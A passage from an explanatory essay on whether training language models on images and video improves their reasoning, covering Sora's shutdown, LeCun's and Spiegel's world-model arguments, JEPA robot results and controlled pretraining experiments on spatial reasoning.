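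The explanations for Sora's shutdown all involve compute. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a significant amount of compute while every leading AI company was short of it. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the capacity for its coding and business products, and that neither the bills nor the copyright disputes were the cause. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026), by contrast, lists operating costs among the causes, along with competition and a change of priorities.

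So OpenAI judged that its chips were more valuable for coding than for consumer video. That is good evidence about revenue and strategy, but weak evidence about what a model learns from video. A spokesperson also told Engadget that the Sora team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI would have had little reason to keep the team working on this if it had valued video only as a product. But the stated purpose is robotics, which doesn't suggest that OpenAI expects video to improve a model's answers in text.

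Sora's closure may not last. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI intended to bring it back, after xAI and Google had continued working on video.

Voice modes and image generators survived. OpenAI's announcement page for Sora now directs visitors to image creation in ChatGPT, and Google updated its Nano Banana image model in October 2026. Voice runs on separate models, and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't work with OpenAI's real-time voice service. In August 2026, OpenAI charged $32 per million tokens of audio input to GPT-Realtime-2 and $4 per million tokens of text, according to ChangeRadar's price-tracking page *OpenAI*.

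The need for speed explains this separation more simply than the product claim does. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting took almost four minutes to begin its answer. That is too slow for a spoken conversation, so a voice product needs a faster model whether or not training on sound makes models more intelligent.

Investors have begun to treat visual generation as a market of its own. 钛媒体's *不卷coding，卷原生多模态世界模型*, a promotional article from July 2026, reports that 智象未来, the Chinese company behind the HiDream image models, had raised more than 2.1 billion yuan in three months while staying out of coding. The article describes coding as a price war in which customers can switch suppliers at almost no cost. But the company's founder, Mei Tao, also presents video generation as a path to a world model. The same product can serve both commercial and scientific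 aims, but its sales won't show whether video generation leads to a world model.

### Why developers' choices can't settle causation

Besides offering different media features, the companies train on different data, use different amounts of compute, and differ in post-training, the later stage that includes the loop of attempts and marks described above. Their models also do different amounts of work on each question. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $26.54 per Index task to test Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.99 to test Gemini 4 Argon, though on an earlier version of the Index. Any of these differences could explain why one model outscores another.

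A product's features also don't reveal how the company trained it. A model that answers only in text may have learned to predict images during training, as some of Kan and colleagues' models did. Its developer may have left out image output to save compute, or to avoid fake photographs and copyright claims. Comparing products can also make media training look more helpful to reasoning than it is. The richest companies can afford both the best language training and the widest range of media products, so the two could go together even if media training added nothing to reasoning.

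Nearly all leading models train on images, which gives supporters of multimodal training a good reply to the whole argument from developers' choices. Anthropic's flagship produces only text, but Anthropic still lists vision alongside coding and reasoning among the improvements in its latest version. Kimi, which trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, says that the trade-off between vision and text disappears at scale.

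The reply rules out the idea that leading companies consider images a distraction. It also shows that the product claim should distinguish input from output, since almost every developer trains its best model to take in images, while producing them remains optional. But it doesn't establish that images improve reasoning in text. Customers want to send a model screenshots, charts and scanned contracts, and that alone would justify the training. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to train a text-only version of its flagship model with the same compute. It has little commercial reason to do so, because that version would cost about as much as the original and be harder to sell.

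## The view that general intelligence needs world models or a body

A third group of researchers agrees that text leaves out too much of the physical world, but doubts that adding images and video to a language model will fix this. They think an intelligent machine has to predict what its actions will do. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, wants machines to learn this by interacting with the world. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks they can learn much of it by watching video, as long as they don't try to predict every pixel.

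### Spiegel's argument

Spiegel's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, June 2025) starts from the premise that a general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. Spiegel holds that nobody can turn such problems entirely into symbols. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI, so someone who uses their definition could accept the rest of Spiegel's argument and still call a system that can't sweep a floor generally intelligent.

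People who think language models have learned a model of the physical world from text alone often cite an experiment with Othello. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of legal moves. They could work out from the network's internal activity which pieces stood where on the board. Learning to predict moves had apparently led the network to keep track of the position.

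Spiegel has two objections. First, a list of Othello moves determines the position exactly, but there is no reason to think that a description in words determines the state of the physical world. Second, the network had learned some shortcuts that don't hold in every game. One was that B4 is empty if it doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. That is true when a player takes A4, but false once someone moves to B4 later. Next-token training rewards a network only for what helps it predict the next token, so if a shortcut is easier to learn than a model of the world, the network will probably learn the shortcut.

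The first objection shows that the Othello result doesn't automatically carry over to language. It doesn't show that text is insufficient, because an incomplete description may still contain enough to answer most questions. The second objection applies to video as well, since a network that predicts frames can also find shortcuts. Shortcuts do cause failures, though. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. A model with a usable map of the city would have found another route.

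Spiegel then argues that fluent language is poor evidence of understanding. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system without that knowledge could treat "the fridge" and "the apple" as separate grammatical classes and learn that the apple can be in the fridge but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn a rule like this for every familiar pair of things. It would then seem to understand size, even though it had only learned a very detailed grammar.

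The weakness of this account is the number of rules it needs. With 10,000 kinds of object there are about 50 million pairs, but a single rule about size covers them all. Chatbots also do well on some questions that seem to call for physical experience. 蒋 writes that if they are asked what happens to a glass knocked off a table, they will explain potential energy, elastic deformation and stress waves at length, where a five-year-old would just say that it breaks. The chatbots' answer shows more than good grammar, but it doesn't establish where the knowledge came from.

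### Why Spiegel doesn't expect more modalities to help

Many developers train a separate network for each modality and then map the outputs into one shared space. Spiegel objects that one picture has many correct captions and one instruction has many correct movements, so there is no single correct point in that space for a matching pair. The shared space also leaves out details that separate decoders later fill in, so each modality may end up with its own version of a concept.

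These criticisms apply most directly to late fusion, and native multimodal training addresses some of them. But Tong and colleagues still use one loss for text and another for images, and Spiegel thinks such separate objectives keep concepts inconsistent.

Spiegel also doubts that text, images and actions are the right way to divide up experience, because people read, look and move with overlapping parts of the mind. Spiegel thinks vision-language models fail to count the letters in a word partly because they can't see what they write. Reasoning models can now count letters by spelling the word out, still without seeing it, so that example is dated. A broader objection is that models learn from concepts people have already formed and may never learn to form new ones.

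Supporters of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argues that methods that exploit more computing power beat methods with human knowledge built in. Spiegel replies that dividing the world into modalities is itself built-in human knowledge. Scaling worked for text and images because huge stocks of both already existed, but no such stock exists for bodily experience.

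Spiegel proposes starting from interaction instead. One perception system would process text, images and video, and one action system would write, handle objects and move around. Specialised processing for each modality would develop only where it proved useful. Spiegel accepts that this approach would be less efficient and might not attract companies. There is little evidence for it so far. The essay cites one of Spiegel's own experiments, in which agents that classified images developed abstract symbols by communicating with each other.

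### How much a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument compares a child's visual experience with a language model's training text. He gave a recent version in September 2026 at ECCV, a computer vision conference. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* gives the talk in Chinese, and Le's *Model Distillation* (2025) records an earlier version. The totals below come from multiplying the figures in each version.

| | Earlier version | September 2026 |
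|---|---|---|
| Tokens of public text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| **Bytes of text** | **2 × 10¹³** | **6 to 9 × 10¹³** |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 (printed as 60,000) |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| **Bytes seen** | **1.2 × 10¹⁵** | **1.2 × 10¹⁴** |
| Bytes seen per byte of text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

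The figure of 60,000 hours must be a mistake, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. Using 16,000 hours, or about 11 a day, gives roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which is LeCun's total.

LeCun concludes that text alone contains far too little information for human-level intelligence. His newer figures support this less well than his old ones. He used to estimate that a four-year-old had taken in 58 times as much data as a model trained on all public text. He now estimates less than twice as much, mainly because he assumes a tenth of the data rate per nerve fibre. Such a model knows far more law than the child but can't load a dishwasher, and this difference comes from what their data is about rather than how much there is.

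The usual reply is that raw vision is highly redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute takes in 120 million bytes at LeCun's rate and learns almost nothing. LeCun's answer, in Le's notes, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of training, a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which would be impossible if the parts had nothing in common. He is right about that, but redundancy also means that a billion bytes of video hold much less than a billion bytes' worth of separate facts, so the byte count still overstates how much there is to learn from vision.

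Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument, because they miss nearly all of these bytes and still learn to talk and reason. This shows that a huge volume of visual data isn't necessary, though not that text would be enough, since these children still have touch, hearing and movement.

### Why LeCun would not predict pixels

LeCun agrees that video matters. He told his ECCV audience that "we need vision" is good news for people in their field. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off, because "if we can do video, we can do everything". But he disagrees with the people who build video generators about what a model should predict.

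A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there is no practical way to list every possible video frame. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Most of the details that distinguish these images are also unpredictable. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, which can't be predicted from the current frame. LeCun thinks that cutting frames into patches and treating them like words doesn't work very well because the details are just as unpredictable.

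He proposes predicting an abstract representation that leaves out such details instead. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity, ignoring the positions of individual molecules.

Flow matching, the method Tong and colleagues use, can generate one plausible image without listing all the others, so the point about probabilities is less damaging than it sounds. LeCun's stronger point is that a model that has to draw every leaf wastes much of its capacity on leaves. Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind isn't convinced that models should compress so heavily. Hafner's Dreamer 4 learns from the pixels of recorded Minecraft games, but Hafner told 蒋's source that it makes its predictions in an abstract space. Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions, by practising inside its own model of the game.

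### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts, an encoder that turns video into a representation (a set of vectors) and a predictor that fills in missing parts of that representation. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper from Meta with LeCun among its authors, train one as follows:

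1. Take a video clip y and remove some of its patches to get x.
2. Run the encoder E on x to get a vector for each remaining patch.
3. Give these vectors to the predictor P, along with markers Δ that show where the missing patches were. P predicts a vector for each missing patch.
4. Run a second encoder E′ on the complete clip to get the correct vectors.
5. Adjust E and P to reduce the difference.

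The loss is

loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(E′(y))‖₁

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, which Assran and colleagues compute only over the missing patches. The model predicts a vector for each missing patch and never produces pixels. If the correct vector for one patch starts 0.5, −1.2 and the prediction starts 0.4, −1.0, the first two entries add 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the sum.

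The encoder could minimize this loss by giving every video the same vector, which would make the predictor always right but teach the model nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues make E′ a slow-moving average of E. The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the correct vectors as fixed instead of adjusting them to match the prediction. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a newer version that replaces the second encoder with a penalty in the loss for representations that become too alike.

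Suppose a ball rolls past a tree. The encoder can reduce the loss by recording the ball's path and dropping the flutter of the leaves, which the predictor can't predict. But the loss doesn't indicate which details a later task will need. If the task were to judge the wind, the leaves would matter more than the ball. Randall Balestriero of Brown University, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, calls this the biggest unknown in the field, according to 蒋.

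So far the model has learned only from observation, but planning also requires predicting what actions do. Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. This predictor takes the current representation and a proposed action and predicts the next representation. A user then supplies a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of many possible actions and keeps those that bring the predicted representation closest to the goal's. It repeats this several times with new actions similar to the best ones, carries out the first step, and replans from a new observation.

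LeCun considers this kind of search essential to intelligence and says that a pure language model doesn't do it. In his view, systems that write many answers and pick the best do a very primitive version of it. That method has still worked well for language models in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

### What JEPA robots can do

Assran and colleagues trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, and the action predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table gives success rates from the second laboratory, over ten trials. Octo is a model trained to imitate more than a million robot recordings. Cosmos is a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. The researchers adapted it to predict the effects of the arm's movements.

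| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

This supports LeCun's claim that predicting representations is a more efficient way to plan. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos took four minutes, even though Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates. But ten trials is a small sample, and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so others might tune it better. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 by manually trying several camera positions until they found one that worked, and by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages for picking and placing.

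Later systems need less help. In *RoboJEPA*, also from Meta, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor with 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, it grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. Larger models did better, and abilities appeared in a regular order. In simulation, learning to move the arm to a target took about 10²⁰ operations of training compute, while learning to push an object took about 10²². The prediction error now seems close to the lowest this recipe and amount of data can reach.

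The same tests produced some of the better evidence against the third view. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model extended to output robot movements. It succeeded in 53% of attempts at picking and placing, the hardest task, compared with RoboJEPA's 27%. It did far worse at grasping (5%) and never completed a lift, possibly because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. The two systems had different training and different kinds of goal, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, a system built by joining modalities to a language model did better at one physical task, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this approach can't work at all.

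Other recent work improves how a JEPA plans. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple distance to the goal with an estimate of how likely an action is to lead there. On a real robot arm, this raised the number of successful trials from 60 to 85 out of 100. With typed instructions instead of a goal picture, the number was 94, so language was useful even for a JEPA. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains prediction and action together and reports that success on long tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

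LeCun's own company has published less about its plans. He left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, with a reported $1 billion seed round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Michael Rabbat, an author of *V-JEPA 2* who now works at AMI, said in September that the firm was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, 2026, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*).

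These robot results all involve simple movements of objects, so they don't show that a JEPA can reason about anything else. 蒋 notes that V-JEPA 2's representations haven't clearly been shown to be rich enough for planning in an open environment. A JEPA can also be part of an ordinary multimodal model. When Assran and colleagues attached their encoder to a language model, the combination answered video questions better than any other model of about 8 billion parameters on several tests.

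### Watching or acting

Spiegel and LeCun differ on how much a machine has to do for itself. LeCun points out that babies under three months learn about faces and moving objects even though they can hardly grasp anything. That learning must come mostly from watching. *V-JEPA 2* applies the same idea, using more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, and its results suggest that this is enough for simple handling of objects. But the robot data was still necessary, because the internet videos don't record which action caused which change. LeCun also describes babies of about eight months as experimenting when they throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall, which requires acting as well as watching.

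Neither researcher has shown that general intelligence requires a body. The case rests mostly on what machines can't yet do. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University observes that a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug. LeCun points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recordings still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has also spent 17 years seeing and moving, and LeCun would say that this experience is what the car lacks.

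LeCun admits that AI can write code and win mathematical olympiads, so further progress of that kind won't change his mind. A robot that clears the table, in turn, wouldn't show that language models lack intelligence. The disagreement is partly about which abilities count. LeCun rejects the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. He measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn.

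### What counts as a world model

The idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry small models of reality in their minds and use them to try out actions in advance. Researchers now use the term more loosely. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says it has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what such a model should represent. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the start-up World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today", ABC News reports. LeCun, who says it is becoming a buzzword, uses it to mean something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

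Whether language models already have world models depends on what the term means. The Othello network has one if an internal record of the current situation is enough, but not if the model must predict the next state of the physical world, as Spiegel requires. World Labs uses the term for systems that generate, reconstruct and simulate scenes. *Atlas* (2026) introduces its latest, which learned from text, images, video and 3D data together from the start. That is native multimodal training, so in this sense the third view hardly differs from the first. Tong and colleagues' multimodal model can also predict what a camera will see after it moves, which is close to what LeCun asks for.

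Researchers also disagree about how close a world model would bring AI to general intelligence. Hafner thinks that a system able to represent the rules by which the world works would be very close to AGI. LeCun considers a world model one of several essential components. Josh Tenenbaum of MIT doubts that larger world models will reproduce human thought, because people also reason about causes and about other minds, and switch between many models to suit the task. Mitchell adds that current systems have no measure of how uncertain their own predictions are, and worries that people will use "world model" as a label for everything that still separates AI from AGI. The taxi study's test doesn't depend on how the term is defined, because it changes the situation and checks whether the system can still find a route.

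## Does pretraining on images improve a model's work with text?

If the transfer claim is right, a model trained on images will do better even at tasks that contain no images. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by training models from scratch, and found that images make very little difference to how well a model predicts ordinary text or answers general questions. But in the most careful of these experiments, models trained on real images were better at reasoning about where things are, even when a question described the scene entirely in words.

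### Why a fair comparison is hard

Suppose researchers train one model on web pages and another on the same web pages plus captioned photographs. If the second model is better at text, the pictures may not be the cause, because its training also included millions of captions, more tokens overall and more compute. The captions could also do harm. A caption like "Oak side table, two drawers, front view" doesn't look much like a news report, and training a model to write captions may make it slightly worse at everything else.

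Fixing the total number of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the model with images in its training data is then trained on less text and may do worse for that reason alone.

The length of the training examples can also matter, because an image adds a few hundred tokens to its caption and so gives the model practice with long inputs. But length alone didn't explain the gain in a controlled test in *Seeing to Generalize* (2026). A text model trained on sequences lengthened with noise reached 57.5% accuracy on unfamiliar text problems, while a model trained on images and text reached 69.5%.

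Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced most of these difficulties in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained models on 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. The average score on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed. But the models trained with images did better on two spatial tests posed in words, one about mazes and one about maps, and their advantage grew with model size. The researchers took this as evidence of transfer from vision. But these models also read the extra captions, and training with 75 billion extra tokens took 30% more compute. Captions often describe where things are, so the words alone might have improved the spatial scores.

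### Adding 520 billion tokens of video or captioned images

Tong and colleagues used far more data. They added 520 billion multimodal tokens to the 520 billion text tokens of their baseline and compared three kinds of added data: video without words, web images with captions (from a collection called MetaCLIP), and a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings that pair movements with the camera images that followed. They measured perplexity on two sets of text that the models had not trained on, one from DCLM, the web collection that supplied the training text, and one from Notes, an in-house collection that resembled the training text less.

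Video gave the best results of the three. On DCLM, the model trained with video matched the text-only baseline or did very slightly better, and on Notes it did slightly worse. Captioned images gave the worst results on both. The full mixture's results were between those two, a little worse than the baseline.

The video result is the most useful for evaluating the transfer claim, because adding wordless footage leaves the text in the training data unchanged. It shows that a model can train on a huge amount of video with almost no harm to its text prediction. It doesn't show much benefit, though, since doubling the number of training tokens barely changed the model's perplexity.

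A set of smaller training runs combined 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion text tokens with the same range of captioned-image tokens. When the amount of text stayed fixed, adding images slightly improved predictions on DCLM and slightly worsened them on Notes. This suggests that training on images makes a model a little worse at handling unfamiliar text.

The network's design may have limited both the harm and the benefit of image training to the model's work with text. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, so the two shared only part of the network. In one comparison, this change alone lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. Separate layers protect text from interference, but when the model processes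 text, it can't use anything learned in the image feed-forward layers.

### The wording of captions

Captioned images did more harm than wordless video, so Tong and colleagues suspected the captions. They compared three sources: MetaCLIP's original web captions, new captions that an AI model wrote for MetaCLIP's images, and captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. To measure how much each source differed from ordinary web text, they took 100,000 samples from it and used another model to turn each sample into a vector that represents its content. They averaged the vectors and compared the result with the average for DCLM:

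distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the average vector for the captions, b is the average for the web text, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the double bars give a vector's length. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.2. The web captions had a distance of 0.196, the Shutterstock captions 0.215 and the rewritten captions 0.286. The Shutterstock and rewritten captions also harmed text prediction more than the web captions did, especially on Notes.

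Training on the rewritten captions instead of the originals made models better at answering questions about images and worse at predicting text. This is the strongest evidence here, because the images were the same and so can't explain the difference. Tong and colleagues had asked the captioning model for one or two dense sentences that never began with "A", "An" or "The", which is an odd way to write.

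This result also casts some doubt on the suggestion that knowledge fails to pass between images and text because captions leave out so much. If that were the main obstacle, more informative captions should have improved text prediction, but they made it worse. Their unusual style could be hiding a benefit, though. Three caption sources are also too few to establish a trend, and an average vector is a crude measure of style. A better test would be to rewrite the captions in the ordinary prose of web pages, keeping the images and information the same, and check whether text prediction still gets worse.

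### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

A model can learn from images by describing them or by generating them. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, tests the two separately. The researchers combined 50 billion tokens of training data for one ability with 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens for another. They measured language ability by perplexity and the average score on 11 text benchmarks.

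| Data added | Effect on text | Effect on image understanding | Effect on image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Steady improvement | Improvement |
| Images to describe | Slightly worse | – | Clear improvement |
| Images to generate | No clear change | No clear change | – |

So training on text makes a model better with images, but training it to describe or generate images doesn't make it better with text. The researchers attribute the slight harm from describing images to the captions, whose text differs from ordinary language data. This agrees with Tong and colleagues. Training the model to generate images, with or without captions, had no consistent effect on its work with text.

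Another experiment in the study weakens the case that the captions are the whole problem. The researchers trained models on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, using the images mostly to teach generation without captions. They varied the images from very simple to realistic and compared each model's text perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

| Images | Change in text perplexity (lower is better) |
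|---|---|
| Single plain colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Natural photographs did slight harm even though the model mostly didn't have to write about them. The effects are tiny. A model trained on 100 billion text tokens in the same study had a perplexity of 19.27, so a change of 0.075 is about 0.4% and a change of 0.211 is about 1%. Every run also used the same random seed (which sets a model's random starting values and the order of its data), so there is no way to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

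Training on images of plain colours improved text prediction, while training on photographs made it worse. A blue square contains no information about the physical world, so if the improvement is real, a small drop in text perplexity after image training is poor evidence that a model has learned about the world from pictures.

The researchers think that training on two modalities has a general benefit, but that complicated images compete with text for the network's limited capacity. They tested this by using plain colours as the images and changing which parts of the network the two modalities shared. When they shared the whole network, text perplexity was 0.272 worse than with text alone. With separate feed-forward layers, it was 0.211 better. When attention was separate too, the improvement shrank to 0.045, and it almost vanished when nothing was shared. The same images can therefore improve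 or worsen a model's performance on text depending on the network's design, so it is risky to generalise from any one model.

The study also includes an experiment on which kinds of knowledge transfer between describing images and drawing them. The researchers used computer-generated scenes of simple objects and removed one concept at a time from either the description data or the drawing data. A model that had learned about yellow only by describing scenes could not draw yellow objects, and shapes didn't transfer either, but knowledge of position, size and number partly transferred. Almost nothing transferred from drawing to describing, apart from a little counting. Overall, knowledge of how a scene is arranged transferred better than knowledge of what its objects look like. The experiment didn't measure transfer to text, but the best test of that shows a similar pattern.

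### Real images against blank padding

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, found a way to change the images and nothing else. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, had the same two lead researchers as the earlier study of mazes and maps. They proceeded as follows:

1. Assemble 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. The 75 billion include both the image patches and the accompanying words.
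2. Train one model from scratch on all of this.
3. Train a second model on the same data in the same order, but replace every image patch with an identical blank token.
4. In both cases, compute the loss on text tokens only.
5. Test both models on questions that contain only text.

Suppose one training example is a photograph with the caption "A grey cat asleep on a piano". The first model receives the image patches and then the caption, so it can use the patches to predict "cat". The second receives the same number of blank tokens and then the same caption, so it can predict "cat" only from the words before it. Both models train on the same text with the same compute and sequence length, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

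Wu and colleagues did this with mixture-of-experts models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. These models use only some of their parameters, called the active ones, for each token.

The models clearly learned something from the images. Padding raised the loss on the text that accompanied images by about 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest. In the fitted trend, this gap grows in proportion to compute to the power 0.256, so ten times the compute makes it about 1.8 times as large.

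On ordinary text, the two kinds of model were almost identical. Wu and colleagues fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget with the formula

loss = E + (C₀ / C)^β

where C is the compute spent on ordinary text, C₀ sets the scale, β determines how quickly the loss falls, and E is the level the curve approaches as compute grows. For both conditions β was 0.198. The values of E were 1.829 and 1.831, which correspond to perplexities of about 6.23 and 6.24. When the researchers compared models of equal size at equal compute, padding changed the loss by somewhere between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average of −0.006%. Pictures made no measurable difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text.

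That supports Tong and colleagues' view that images don't in themselves harm a model's language ability. It doesn't test whether captions do, since both models were trained on them.

The models also scored similarly on 15 general language benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, logic and coding. Their scores differed more on 15 tests of spatial reasoning.

| Active parameters | General language, images (%) | General language, padding (%) | Spatial reasoning, images (%) | Spatial reasoning, padding (%) |
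|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 21.95 | 21.96 | 15.41 | 15.10 |
| 128 million | 24.34 | 24.25 | 24.28 | 20.66 |
| 340 million | 30.03 | 29.25 | 25.01 | 25.03 |
| 590 million | 34.00 | 34.36 | 28.13 | 26.97 |
| 874 million | 36.96 | 36.64 | 30.27 | 29.05 |
| 3 billion | 46.33 | 45.75 | 44.25 | 39.87 |

The averages for general language are similar because larger differences on individual tests mostly cancel out. At the largest size, the model trained with images was 4.3 points ahead on questions about social situations and 4.2 points behind on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In mathematics, it was 1.4 points behind on one test and level on the other. These results don't suggest that training on images improves a model's reasoning in general.

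### Spatial reasoning without pictures

All 15 spatial tests describe their problems in words or symbols. Wu and colleagues sorted them into six groups and gave each group equal weight. The table shows the results for the largest models. The last column gives the average gap over 13 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at regular points during training.

| Task group | Example of a task | Images (%) | Padding (%) | Final gap | Average gap during training |
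|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planning | Stack blocks in a given order | 27.6 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Localization | Find or count objects in a described scene | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Geometry | Identify a shape from its coordinates | 48.1 | 44.0 | 4.1 | Within 0.6 of zero |
| Physical common sense | Choose a way to do an everyday task | 61.2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | Within 0.6 of zero |
| Spatial relations | Work out which object is left of another | 44.0 | 41.2 | 2.8 | Within 0.6 of zero |
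| Navigation | Follow a route and say where it ends | 44.6 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Average of the groups | | 44.3 | 39.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The model with images finished ahead in every group and on 12 of the 15 individual tests, but the final scores exaggerate its lead. The gap averaged 1.9 points over the whole of training, less than half the final figure, and the padding model was narrowly ahead at three of the 13 checkpoints. Scores also changed sharply between checkpoints. On the planning test, the padding model rose from 5.9% to 21.0% in the last 25 billion tokens of training. Wu and colleagues reported a final gap of 6.6 points on that test, but it was 16 points one checkpoint earlier and 0.3 points one checkpoint before that.

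The average gaps are better evidence, and they show lasting gains in only three groups: planning, localization and navigation. On the planning test, the model trained with images was ahead at 12 of the 13 checkpoints. Noise in the test itself is unlikely to explain that lead, but all 13 checkpoints come from one pair of training runs, and a different random seed might have given another result.

Wu and colleagues point out that these three groups require a model to keep track of an arrangement as it reads or as things move. The other groups depend more on rules, stated relations or facts that a model can pick up from text. Someone can learn from books that a wet floor is slippery, but following six turns through a described building requires something more like a map. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the groups overlap and the researchers don't claim to know how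 image training helps with such tasks.

Spatial reasoning can improve while the text loss stays the same, because the loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, and very few of those tokens depend on working out a layout. A model could get much better at predicting those few tokens without visibly changing the average. The perplexity results of Tong and colleagues therefore can't rule out a narrow benefit from video.

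Scale had a much larger effect than images did. The padding model's spatial score rose by 10.8 points between 874 million and 3 billion active parameters, even though neither size was trained on images. This supports the view that text contains a good deal of spatial knowledge that a large enough model can learn. Images added to that knowledge in this experiment, but models could learn most of it without them.

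### A tower of ten blocks

The planning test, Blocksworld, has 491 problems. Each describes separate blocks on a table and a tower to build from them. The model has to list every action. It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. An answer counts as correct only if every action is legal and the tower is complete.

In one problem, the model must build a tower of ten blocks in the order f, a, k, j, h, g, e, c, d, i, from bottom to top. The largest model trained on images put a on f, then k on a, and so on until it put i on d. That took 18 actions, all legal, and the model succeeded in all four attempts. The padding model of the same size failed all four times. In its first attempt, it put a on f, i on a and d on i, then stopped. Those moves were also legal, but only the first matched the required order.

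Wu and colleagues chose this problem as an illustration, and it exaggerates the difference on tall towers. With five to 12 blocks, the model trained on images succeeded in 16.6% of attempts and the padding model in 13.0%. With three or four blocks, the model trained on images succeeded in 67.5% and the padding model in about 50%, a figure inferred from the overall totals. The advantage of the model trained on images was therefore mainly on short towers, where it had only a few positions to remember.

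The two models also failed in different ways. Each made 1,964 attempts.

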